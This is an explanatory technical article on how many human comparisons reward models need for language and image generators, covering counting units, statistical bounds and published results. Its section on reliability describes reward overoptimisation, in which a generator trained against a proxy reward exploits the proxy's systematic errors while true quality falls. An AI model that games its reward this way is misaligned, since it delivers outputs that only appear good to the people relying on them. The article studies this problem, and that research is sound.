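# How much human preference data reward models need for images and for language

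## What is a reward model, and how is its data counted?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, which is higher for outputs that people are more likely to prefer. Developers train it on human judgements, then use it in place of human raters because it can score far more outputs than they can. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, is used for both chatbots and image generators. It is needed because nobody can write a formula for a kind answer or an attractive picture, though most people can say which of two they prefer.

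Such judgements cost money. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at about $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown out. The number of judgements a reward model needs therefore matters for budgets as well as for science, and a team building an image generator needs to know whether the figures from chatbots apply to it. However, the figures often count different things, so they can't be compared directly.

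### From a judgement to a score

Collecting preference data starts with a prompt, such as "a lighthouse in a storm" or "explain inflation to a ten-year-old". A generator produces several outputs, called candidates, for each prompt. A rater looks at two candidates and says which is better, and each such judgement is called a comparison.

The network that learns from comparisons is already pretrained. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, from a GPT-3 language model they had already tuned on human-written answers. They removed the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next word, and had the network output a single number instead. For images, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, started from BLIP, a network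 pretrained on images with captions. They combined its image and text features and added a small network on top that outputs one number. The pretrained part is called the backbone. It greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed, because they only have to teach the model which of the things it can already represent people care about, not grammar or what a human hand looks like.

What remains is to connect a number for each candidate with a choice between two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each candidate has a reward r, and that the probability of a rater preferring A to B is

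P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Suppose the reward model scores candidate A at 1.2 and candidate B at 0.4, a difference of 0.8. The predicted probability that a rater chooses A is 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 0.69.

Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

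loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

If the rater chose A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater chose B, which the model gave a probability of only 0.31, the loss is 1.17. The push on the weights is proportional to one minus the probability the model gave the rater's choice, so it is more than twice as strong for the unexpected choice as for the expected one (0.69 against 0.31). Xu and colleagues use the same loss for images, so the two domains don't differ in their objective.

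The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability of 0.69, so a reward of 1.2 means nothing by itself. Developers have to choose a zero point themselves. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by their raters averaged zero.

The formula also assumes that people's preferences among the candidates for a prompt fit on one scale. This is a fairly strong assumption, because it rules out a systematic preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. Lambert objects that real preferences drift while raters work, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular. He still calls the model a useful approximation in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and the results of the past several years seem to support this. However, collecting more data of the same kind will not fix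 the model's errors where the assumption fails.

### What papers count as "data"

One paper gives the size of its dataset in prompts, another in comparisons, and a third in binary labels (a good-or-bad verdict on a single candidate). Others give the number of raters or the months of work. These units can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate.

In ImageReward, for example, Xu and colleagues selected 10,000 prompts from real users, each with 4 to 9 generated images, which made 177,304 possible pairs. Two months of annotation produced 136,892 comparisons from only 8,878 prompts, about 15 per prompt. Raters ranked each prompt's images from best to worst, and the researchers derived the comparisons from those rankings. A ranking of k candidates yields k(k−1)/2 comparisons, so four candidates yield 6 and nine yield 36.

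Ties lower the number. The raters had five slots to sort images into, with at most two images per slot, so nine images forced at least four ties and left at most 32 comparisons. Other ways of asking give other counts again, as simple arithmetic for one prompt with nine candidates shows:

| What the rater does | What the dataset gains |
|---|---|
| Judges one pair | 1 comparison |
| Picks the single best candidate | 8 comparisons, none of them among the losers |
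| Marks each candidate good or bad | 9 binary labels, from which 0 to 20 comparisons follow |
| Sorts into five slots, at most two per slot | At most 32 comparisons |
| Ranks all nine without ties | 36 comparisons |

The 36 comparisons in the last row provide much less information than 36 comparisons from 36 prompts. Once a rater has ranked nine candidates, the eight comparisons between neighbours determine the other 28. If the rater misread the prompt or has an unusual preference, that affects the whole set. ImageReward's average of 17.7 possible pairs per prompt implies at most about six and a half images per prompt, and therefore five or six neighbouring pairs. Over 8,878 prompts, this gives a rough estimate of under 50,000 neighbouring pairs, assuming the discarded prompts had about as many images as the others. So perhaps a third of the comparisons in the headline number were not already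 implied by the rest.

The overlap can harm training too, if developers ignore it. Ouyang and colleagues also had raters rank between 4 and 9 answers per prompt, to collect comparisons faster. When they shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning it learned the peculiarities of its training examples and got worse on new ones. Each answer appeared in up to eight comparisons, so the model trained on it up to eight times per pass. The researchers fixed this by processing all comparisons from one prompt together and dividing the loss by the number of comparisons, after which accuracy on new data improved considerably. The division gives every prompt the same weight, whether it has 6 comparisons or 36.

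Their reward model dataset had about 33,000 prompts. Leaving ties aside, that gives about 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, depending on how many answers each prompt had. One table could therefore list "33,000" and another "a million" for the same data.

Counting only prompts would understate the data, since a ranking of nine answers surely provides more information than one choice between two. A middle course is to treat the whole ranking as a single observation, as the Plackett–Luce model does. It assumes that the rater picks the best of all k candidates, then the best of those left, and so on, and it multiplies the probabilities of these picks. With two candidates, it reduces to Bradley–Terry. Plackett–Luce is statistically tidier, but most developers still train on pairs.

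The same overlap affects test sets. ImageReward's main test set holds 6,399 comparisons from 466 prompts. For a model that is correct about two-thirds of the time, 6,399 independent comparisons would give a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, while 466 would give 2.2. The real uncertainty lies between these figures, so a one-point improvement on such a test could be due to chance.

Binary labels, such as a thumbs up or down, depend on each rater's standard for "good", whereas a comparison only requires the rater to order two candidates. A strict rater and a lenient one can agree on every pair but may disagree on the binary labels for half the candidates. However, a binary label requires only one candidate, and a product can collect it from any user with one click. Developers can train the reward model directly on these labels by having it predict the probability of a "good" verdict,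 or they can pair a good candidate with a bad one for the same prompt and use the Bradley–Terry model.

Graded judgements hold more information than either. Some raters mark how much better A is on a scale of several points, and Meta used the size of that gap in the loss for Llama 2. Lambert reports that Meta stopped doing this for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns, and that most developers reduce graded answers to "chosen" and "rejected". So two datasets with the same number of comparisons may have taken quite different amounts of human effort.

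The number of raters is counted separately from the number of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues split about 40 contractors into five groups, trained reward models on comparisons from four groups, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of new raters 69.6% of the time. The drop is small, but all the contractors had passed the same screening, so it may be larger for raters selected differently.

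Of all these units, working time is the closest to money but the hardest to convert into a number of comparisons. A glance at two pictures and a careful reading of two long answers each count as one comparison. Even for images alone, working time is only a loose guide to the number of comparisons. Before ranking anything, ImageReward's raters categorised the prompt, ticked boxes for problems such as distorted bodies and scored every image on three seven-point scales. Inspectors also checked their work, so much of those two months went to tasks other than comparing images.

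### Three standards of reliability

How much data is enough also depends on what the reward model has to do. The least demanding task is to predict human choices that were not in its training data. To test this, researchers set aside some comparisons, score both candidates in each with the trained model, and count how often the one the human picked gets the higher score. This share is the preference accuracy, and guessing gives 50%. Preference accuracy, which Lambert calls "a proxy for a proxy", is easy to measure, and most published data curves use it. But it ignores how large an error is and tests the model only on ordinary candidates.

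Choosing well from a large batch is harder than choosing between two candidates. In best-of-n, the generator produces n candidates for a prompt and the reward model keeps the one with the highest score. This favors candidates that the reward model overrates. Suppose a reward model works well except that it gives absurdly high scores to one candidate in a hundred. Only about 2% of random pairs contain such a candidate, so preference accuracy hardly drops, but 47% of batches of 64 contain at least one, and the reward model then selects it. Xu and colleagues therefore ran a separate test in which scorers selected from 9, 25 or 64 images per prompt and people judged the selections.

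A reward model's hardest task is to stay accurate while a generator is being trained against it. In each training step, the generator produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the generator's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Over many steps, the outputs drift away from the kind that raters saw, so the reward model must score material that its training data never covered.

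KL divergence measures the drift. Each output of the trained generator is some number of times as likely as it was under the original generator, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio. It is zero if nothing has changed, and at 3 a typical output is about twenty times as likely as before. Best-of-n changes no weights, but it also has a KL divergence because it changes which outputs are returned. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula log n − (n−1)/n, which gives 0.2 for the better of two candidates, 3.2 for the best of 64 and about 6 for the best of 1,000. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reaches a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so equal values do not mean equal amounts of optimisation across the two methods.

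As optimisation proceeds, the reward model's score keeps rising, but true quality rises only for a while, then levels off or falls. That later stage is called overoptimisation. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. To observe it without paying people to grade every step, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human graders. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels, optimised against a proxy, and tracked the gold score.

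Random error in the proxy explains only part of the observed result. If a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, then selecting for higher scores still raises quality, but on average by only half as much as the score. For quality to fall, the proxy must have systematic errors, such as giving high scores to a group of outputs that a person would not rate highly.

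Some theorists judge an estimated reward model by how well a policy (a rule for choosing outputs) performs when it always takes the highest-scoring output, as Zhu and colleagues (2023) do in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. As a partial remedy, practitioners can have raters compare outputs from the latest generator and train a new reward model on those comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, though most of their comparisons came from generators that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Comparisons collected before that training cover different outputs from those collected halfway through, and you can't tell from a dataset's total how many of each it contains.

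## What does statistical theory say about the number of comparisons?

The clearest theoretical result is for a simplified reward model with a frozen backbone. For each prompt and candidate, the backbone outputs d numbers, called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, so training only has to find the d weights. Zhu and colleagues prove in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that the error shrinks roughly as the square root of d/n, where n is the number of comparisons.

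### The square-root bound

Write φ(s, a) for the features of candidate a for prompt s, and θ* for the true weights, so that the true reward is θ*·φ(s, a). Raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. The maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ is the set of weights that makes their choices most probable, which is also what ordinary reward model training looks for. For any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

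‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C · √[ (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ], measured in the norm of Σ + λI

The symbols have these meanings:

- δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and C is a constant that the proof leaves unspecified.
- B is the greatest length allowed for the weight vector, and L the greatest length of a feature vector.
- γ is 1/(2 + exp(2LB) + exp(−2LB)), the variance of a rater's choice when two candidates are as far apart as the model allows. (The lemma itself has LB here, but its proof uses 2LB.)
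- Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the dataset, where x is the difference between the two candidates' features in one comparison.
- I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that keeps the formula usable when some features never vary. If they all vary, λ can be zero.

The bound applies to the Σ-norm of the error v in the weights, √(vᵀΣv), which equals the root mean square of v·x over the comparisons in the dataset. Since v·x is the error in the predicted reward difference for one pair, the bound limits the typical error on pairs like those the raters saw. It doesn't limit the error in each weight or the error on outputs of another kind.

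You can't read a number of comparisons directly off the bound. Besides the unknown C, the factor 1/γ² is 91 if rewards can differ by at most 2, and about 3,200 if they can differ by 4. Standard large-sample theory for the same estimate is more useful here. For candidates close in reward, it gives a typical error of about 2√(d/n), and so the following counts:

| Features that matter | Comparisons for an error of 0.4 | For 0.2 | For 0.1 |
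|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,250 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 200 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 1,000 | 25,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |

Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features, d, takes twice as many. Greater confidence requires few extra comparisons. Lowering δ, the probability that the error bound fails, from 5% to 0.1% raises log(1/δ) from 3.0 to 6.9, a small increase when d is 100.

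How small the error must be depends on how much the two candidates in a pair differ in reward. If they differ by 0.8, an error of 0.2 almost never reverses their order. If they differ by 0.1, it reverses the order about 31% of the time, and quadrupling the data only lowers this to 16%. Much of the data needed for a very accurate reward model therefore goes toward correctly ordering pairs on which people are nearly split anyway.

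The model can't learn the weight of a feature that never differs within a pair. If both images in every comparison have the same resolution, then x is zero for that feature and its weight can take any value without affecting the fit, however many such comparisons are collected. If a feature differs within only 1% of 10,000 pairs, only those 100 pairs provide information about its weight, and the error in that weight is about ten times what it would be if the feature differed within all of them.

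### Why an accurate estimate can still choose badly

The norm gives little weight to rare kinds of comparison, but a generator trained against the reward model may end up producing exactly the outputs they concern. Zhu and colleagues construct a small example in which this happens. It has one prompt, four candidates and three features with true weights −1, 0.1 and 0.9:

| Candidate | Features | True reward |
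|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0 | −0.9 |
| B | 1, 0, 0 | −1.0 |
| C | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| D | 0, 1, 0 | 0.1 |

Raters compare A with B n − 1 times, and B with C once. The many A–B comparisons determine the second weight accurately, but the first depends on the single B–C comparison. There is a 27% probability that the rater prefers B to C in that comparison, although B is worse. The estimate then gives the first feature a positive weight, and a policy based on it picks A or B, whose reward is at least 1.0 lower than D's. More A–B comparisons don't correct this error, so the expected loss stays above 0.1 for every n. But the error in the norm goes to zero, because the B–C comparison makes up only 1/n of the average.

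Their remedy is a pessimistic algorithm, which collects all the weights compatible with the data, given the bound, and scores each policy by the lowest reward that any of these weights would give it. This lowers the scores of A and B a lot, because they rely on the barely tested first feature, but lowers D's score little, because D relies only on the second. With enough data, the pessimistic policy picks D, or at worst C, although no rater ever saw D. In a simulation with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeated 100 times at each size, the plain estimate converged in the norm but kept leading to bad choices, while the loss of the pessimistic policy shrank towards zero.

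In general, the pessimistic policy's loss is at most the error bound multiplied by a coverage coefficient, which measures how far the features of the best outputs lie outside the directions that the comparisons explored. If this coefficient doubles, it takes four times the comparisons to compensate. Only the best outputs need good coverage, which is convenient because nobody can collect comparisons on every kind of bad one. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for a given level of coverage, no method can beat the √(d/n) rate in the worst case. (The most reward that any method could extract from a given number of comparisons follows a different law, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive.)

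Developers can't run this algorithm directly on a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues regard the usual penalty for moving away from the original generator as an approximate substitute. The penalty, which Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, keeps outputs near the region that the comparisons cover.

The four-candidate example needs pessimism because its dataset is fixed. A system that gathers new comparisons in every round can do without it, because if it wrongly favored A, it could get fresh comparisons involving A and correct itself. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives guarantees for a method without pessimism in this setting, with a total loss over T rounds that grows only as the logarithm of T.

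Practical evidence also suggests that coverage matters. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that higher preference accuracy does not necessarily improve best-of-n selection. Retraining on the policy's own verified outputs improved caption selection but lowered benchmark accuracy.

### How much a ranking adds

Zhu and colleagues also give bounds for rankings of K candidates, whether developers fit each ranking whole with the Plackett–Luce model or split it into pairs. In both bounds, n is the number of rankings, not pairs. They show that both estimates converge and that the whole-ranking estimate has the smaller variance in large samples. Its bound is worse, with an extra factor of K⁴ under the root, but they attribute this to a loose proof.

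These bounds don't show how many independent comparisons a ranking is worth, but one can calculate this for candidates with nearly equal rewards and unrelated features by comparing the statistical information in a ranking with that in a single comparison. A whole ranking of four is then worth about 3.8 independent comparisons, and a ranking of nine about 12.3. Splitting the rankings into pairs reduces these values to 3.6 and 10.8. The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine therefore hold less than a third of the information in 36 independent comparisons, but splitting the ranking loses only about an eighth of its information. This fits the simulations by Zhu and colleagues, in which the whole-ranking estimate had lower error than the pairwise one, by a larger margin for nine candidates than for four. The small loss from splitting also helps explain why so many developers are content to train on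 pairs.

People can also rank only a limited number of options at once. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research that recommends asking people to rank no more than seven. Some raters for InstructGPT and ImageReward had to rank nine.

### Where images and text come in

The bound has the same form for images and text, because φ(s, a) is a list of numbers for both. The domain can change the required number of comparisons only through the quantities in the formula, which reflect how many features matter to people, how well the backbone represents them, how much the candidates vary in each feature, and the range of rewards (through γ).

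One step of the proof shows how the backbone affects the number of comparisons needed. The d in the bound comes from a sum with one term, μ/(μ + λ), for each direction in feature space, where μ is the average squared difference between paired candidates in that direction. Each term is below one, so the proof uses d as an upper bound on the sum. But the sum can be far smaller than d, and it serves as an effective number of features. Suppose a backbone outputs 4,096 features, and candidates differ strongly in 100 directions (μ = 1) and hardly at all in the rest (μ = 0.0001). With λ = 0.01, the sum is about 139, so the model needs comparisons for about 139 features instead of 4,096.

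A good backbone helps by concentrating what people care about in a few directions along which candidates clearly differ. A poor one may spread the same information over hundreds of features. It may also encode the information in a form that no weighted sum of them can extract, in which case more comparisons won't help while the backbone stays frozen.

Frozen features work fairly well in both domains. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, trained only a linear layer on a frozen Llama model with 8 billion parameters. With 10,000 comparisons, it reached 74% to 82% accuracy, depending on the training dataset, on test pairs labelled by another reward model. For vision–language models, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* finds that a linear layer on frozen features makes a strong reward model when trained on altered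 captions. Neither these results nor the theory establish which domain needs more human comparisons. A backbone probably represents the sharpness of a photo better than the validity of a proof, but some properties of images may also be hard to represent, such as whether a picture contains exactly seven birds.

### How far real reward models depart from the assumptions

The bound assumes features that are known in advance and stay fixed. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) notes that theorists widely use the linear assumption, usually with the final layer of a frozen language model as φ. But the backbone of InstructGPT's reward model was trained too, so its features changed while the model learned how to weight them. Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound has an error term that doesn't go to zero as n grows. They leave removing it as an open problem.

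Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, do not assume that the features are known. Their bound on the squared error of the reward shrinks as n^(−β/(d+2β)), where n is the number of comparisons, d is now the dimension of the raw input and β measures how smooth the true reward is. With 10 input dimensions and β = 2, the exponent is −1/7, so halving the squared error takes 128 times as many comparisons, compared with twice as many in the linear case. With 100 dimensions it takes about 4.5 quadrillion times as many, and a small colour image has hundreds of thousands of input values. This is a worst case over all smooth rewards, but it shows why nobody could train a reward model from raw pixels on human comparisons alone without some helpful structure. Luo and colleagues also prove a faster rate when raters clearly prefer the best candidate.

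A fine-tuned network presumably lies between these cases, since pretraining gives it most of its features and the comparisons adjust them. The square-root rule may therefore overestimate how quickly its error falls as comparisons are added. Pukdee and colleagues trained small two-layer networks on synthetic comparisons with a known true reward. When they increased the number of comparisons 16-fold, from 2,048 to 32,768, the error fell by a factor of 1.9, compared with the factor of 4 predicted by the square-root rule.

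Their own theory applies to any class of reward functions. It depends on the margin (how far apart the rewards of two candidates are) and on connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons constrain the reward differences that matter at test time. In the linear case, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix like Σ, so it is zero if the candidates never vary in some direction.

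The Llama experiment shows the effect at a fixed n. With 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets, accuracy on general-purpose test pairs differed by up to eight points. The two safety datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, gave 74.0% and 74.8%. SHP had smaller margins but far better connectivity, and reached 78.4%. UltraFeedback, from which the test pairs also came, had less connectivity than SHP but the largest margins, and reached 82.2%. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) applies the same two quantities to datasets whose preferred candidate is the best of several.

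The bound also assumes one shared reward. To measure the error when this assumption fails, Pukdee and colleagues generated synthetic preferences that no Bradley–Terry model can fit. Raising the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 cut the average error in predicted probabilities from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with a drop from 6.9 to 2.8 points for preferences that did fit the model.

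Richer features may even make this problem worse. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) considers comparisons pooled from many raters, which can form cycles even if each rater is consistent. Richer features let the model distinguish more cases, but they also expose disagreements that no single reward can fit. *SharedRep-RLHF* relaxes the assumption that one reward fits all raters by giving each group of raters its own output on top of a shared layer, but each output then has to be trained on that group's comparisons.

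Finally, the bound assumes that noise is independent across comparisons. In practice, one rater's habits recur in hundreds of judgements. Suppose raters differ in how much weight they give to bright colours, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average weight among 40 raters will then typically differ from the population average by about 0.08, whether each rater makes a hundred comparisons or ten thousand.

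## How much data have language reward models needed?

The first reward models for large language models learned from tens of thousands of human comparisons. Since 2025, some developers have trained on more than ten million comparisons, few or none of which come from hired raters, while others have gotten competitive results from a few thousand carefully made examples.

### The early curves

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) measured how reward model accuracy grows with data on a single task, writing short summaries of Reddit posts. The summaries came from the generator the researchers were training, its starting version, simpler baselines and the people who wrote the posts. During paid training, raters first judged a shared set of pairs and sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers preferred. For each pair, they wrote what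 the two summaries seemed to mean before seeing the post, then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. The final set of 64,832 comparisons took thousands of hours, or roughly two minutes or more per comparison.

The researchers trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised preference accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of model size raised it by about 1.8. Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons therefore added only about 3.3 points, while going from the smallest model to the largest added about 11. At these rates, a developer needs about three times as many comparisons to match the gain from doubling the model's size. Gaining another 3.3 points from data alone would take about 512,000 comparisons. Accuracy can't keep rising forever, because raters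 disagree about many pairs and no model can reliably predict a choice that is partly random.

Trained on all the data, the model with 6.7 billion parameters was nearly as accurate as a single human. It also transferred well to summaries of news articles, which it had never trained on. It agreed with raters on these 66.5% of the time, and raters agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. But it was clearly biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the model preferred the better version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human evaluators.

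Even poor labels were useful at this scale. Removing comparisons that raters made with low confidence reduced accuracy, and removing the raters with the lowest agreement rates did not improve it.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) extended such measurements to open conversation. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one, which the reward model learned to score lower. The base dataset had about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. The researchers trained models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters for a single pass over the data, so each training curve also shows roughly how accurate the model would have been with less data. Accuracy rose approximately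 with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as it had for summaries. The trends were more regular when a model learned only helpfulness or only harmlessness than when it learned both.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had to cover a much wider range of requests. About four-fifths of their roughly 33,000 prompts came from customers of OpenAI's programming interface, and hired contractors wrote the rest. The reward model had 6 billion parameters and predicted the choices of new raters with about 70% accuracy, similar to other early projects. They used a single dataset size, so we can't tell whether half as many prompts would have been enough. Synthetic experiments give a clearer picture of the lower end of the range. In these, Gao and colleagues saw almost no learning below about 2,000 comparisons.

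### Fifteen million forum votes

Labeling 15 million comparisons at two minutes each would take half a million hours. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoided this work by using votes already cast on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. It compared two answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. The labels therefore come from the sites' users, not from hired raters following instructions.

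The choice of forum made a large difference. The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter backbone separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites and tested it on RewardBench, a widely used set of comparisons covering chat, reasoning and safety. Accuracy was 84.4% with pairs from StackExchange, 77.0% with Reddit and 69.0% with Quora. Pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3%. Much of what the model learned from votes on mathematical answers therefore carried over to other subjects.

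They then trained backbones with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million StackExchange pairs and measured the loss on twelve other test sets. All three models kept improving at spotting planted flaws, such as a factual error or a well-written answer to a different question. On six tests with verifiable answers, covering mathematics, code and general knowledge, the benefit depended on the backbone. The smallest model improved on none of them, the middle one improved slightly on two but got worse on harder ones, and only the largest improved on all six.

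More votes did not help any of the models predict subjective preferences. The researchers tested this on choices by chatbot users, ratings by trained annotators and judgements by GPT-4, and the loss soon levelled off or rose. They suspect style is the reason, because their models relied less on length and formatting as training went on, while many chatbot users and AI judges favour long, heavily formatted answers. After they corrected for style, the largest model did better than the medium-sized one on most of these tests, but more training data still brought no improvement. Style can't be the whole explanation, since the correction hardly changed the results for trained annotators, where the loss had also stopped falling. Votes on technical answers may contain little information about what people want from a chatbot.

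The training curves also show that a modest dataset was enough for the model to learn that StackExchange users usually preferred the longer answer, and that nearly all the remaining data went into learning the exceptions. Very early on, the model was right 82% of the time when users had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the number of pairs.

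### Forty million pairs, mostly with machine-made labels

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and selected 26 million for training. People checked only a small part of the collection, in the first of two stages.

The first stage started from 80,000 pairs. Human annotators verified some of them, using search engines, language models and code execution where necessary, but had to make the final judgement themselves. The researchers then repeated a cycle eight times:

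1. They trained a reward model and tested it on the human-checked pairs.
2. They searched the unchecked pairs for ones similar to those it got wrong or was unsure about.
3. Several language models labelled these new pairs, with similar human-checked examples in the prompt as a guide.

The first stage covered fewer than a million pairs. The second stage involved no people. The researchers kept a pair if its existing label matched the prediction of the best reward model so far, and otherwise used the language models to judge it again. They also trained another reward model only on human-checked pairs and used it as a further filter. All pairs that came with human labels had gone into the first stage, so at most about 4% of the 26 million pairs can have a human label. The true share is probably much lower, since language models also did much of the labelling in the first stage.

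The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. In a trial with an earlier version of the dataset, about 290,000 curated pairs were enough to outperform the 70-billion-parameter model.

Without curation, adding another 12 million pairs to the starting set did not raise accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues found that even low-confidence labels help, but their labels all came from trained raters applying the same instructions to the same task, so the errors could partly cancel out. The public pairs came from dozens of projects with different standards, and many were labeled by language models, whose errors are more likely to be in the same direction.

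Liu, Zeng and colleagues measured the value of human checking in the first cycle. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points over the starting model, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models similar human-checked examples improved their filtering by 0.9 points. The way people worked, which a count of human comparisons doesn't capture, mattered just as much. In a separate trial, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points. Giving them notes on what a good answer to each prompt should contain raised the gain to 1.1 points, and adding search engines and other tools raised it to 3.2.

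Adding more data improved accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. The researchers trained another version that also used pairs from the 14 million they had discarded, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. Accuracy rose from 86.5% to 93.5% on pairs where the worse answer had the more attractive style. On a newer version of RewardBench, it rose from 77.6% to 83.1% for mathematics, but only from 66.2% to 67.8% for following precise instructions. Accuracy on chatbot users' choices also rose, from 77.3% to 79.8%, although forum votes had not improved it. So more data can also improve accuracy on subjective preferences, probably as long as the data reflects the same kind of preference.

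### What a few thousand examples can do

HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, has only about 7,000 comparisons, but several trained annotators judged the answers under detailed guidelines, with checks on whether they agreed. NVIDIA used it to train a reward model with a 70-billion-parameter Llama backbone. In the tests by Liu, Zeng and colleagues, this model scored 93.9% on RewardBench and averaged 71.6% across all seven benchmarks. Their own smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters and 26 million training pairs, averaged 70.9%. On average, then, a backbone more than a hundred times as large made up for having thousands of times less preference data.

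The successor, HelpSteer3-Preference (2025), has more than 40,000 samples and adds science, programming and many languages. Covering these extra kinds of request took several times as much data, even in a series known for small, careful datasets.

*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses two language models to compare a pair of responses. The first, a rubric generator, reads the prompt and both responses and writes a few rules for judging them, for example that a summary must not break off mid-sentence. The second, a judge, applies these rules and picks the better response. It outputs a choice instead of a score, so developers would have to adapt it before using it like an ordinary reward model.

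The generator learned from rubrics written by a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. The researchers took existing pairs from OpenRubrics, a public collection that draws on both human-labelled and machine-labelled datasets. For each pair, Qwen3-235B analysed the two candidates, citing the relevant passages, and then wrote rules that explained the difference. The researchers kept these rules only if a model that followed them arrived at the pair's existing label. Each training example therefore contains a strong model's written explanation as well as a preference, so 1,000 of them are much more informative than 1,000 ordinary comparisons.

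An untrained 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 85.6% on three benchmarks when the generator was trained on 1,000 examples, and 86.0% with 12,000. The gain is about 0.1 points per doubling of the data, roughly a tenth of the rate for summaries in 2020, though the tests differ. Since 1,000 was the smallest size tested, these results don't show how few examples would be enough. Training the judge as well improved its accuracy up to about 3,000 examples, after which accuracy levelled off, even with 20,000.

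Most of this performance came from the backbone, since the same 8-billion-parameter model averaged 76.4% without any rubric. Rubrics from a generator trained without the detailed comparison of candidates raised the average to 79.0%, and the full method, with 3,000 examples, raised it to 85.8%.

### Why both approaches work

On the same backbone, Qwen3-8B, the model that Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained on 26 million pairs also averages 85.8% on the three benchmarks used in *CDRRM*. The two papers use slightly different scoring, and two older models that appear in both score one to two points higher in *CDRRM*, so the larger dataset may have a slight advantage. Still, 3,000 explained examples came surprisingly close to 26 million comparisons. The *CDRRM* model is slower, though, because it has to write out rules before every judgement, and it depends on a much larger model to produce its training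 examples.

The theory for frozen features explains how so few examples can be enough. A strong backbone already recognises most of the properties people care about, and a rubric specifies which ones matter for a given prompt. A conventional reward model has to infer which properties matter from many unexplained choices, each providing at most one bit of information.

Preference data from elsewhere can also do part of the work in advance. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their 72-billion-parameter backbone on three public datasets, with and without first training it on the forum votes. The table gives accuracy in percent, corrected for answer style, without the votes and then with them:

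| Fine-tuning data | Chatbot users' choices | Mathematics | Code | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 64.8 → 66.7 | 69.9 → 77.2 | 60.8 → 69.3 | 69.4 → 70.3 |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 pairs | 65.1 → 66.9 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 69.6 → 68.4 |
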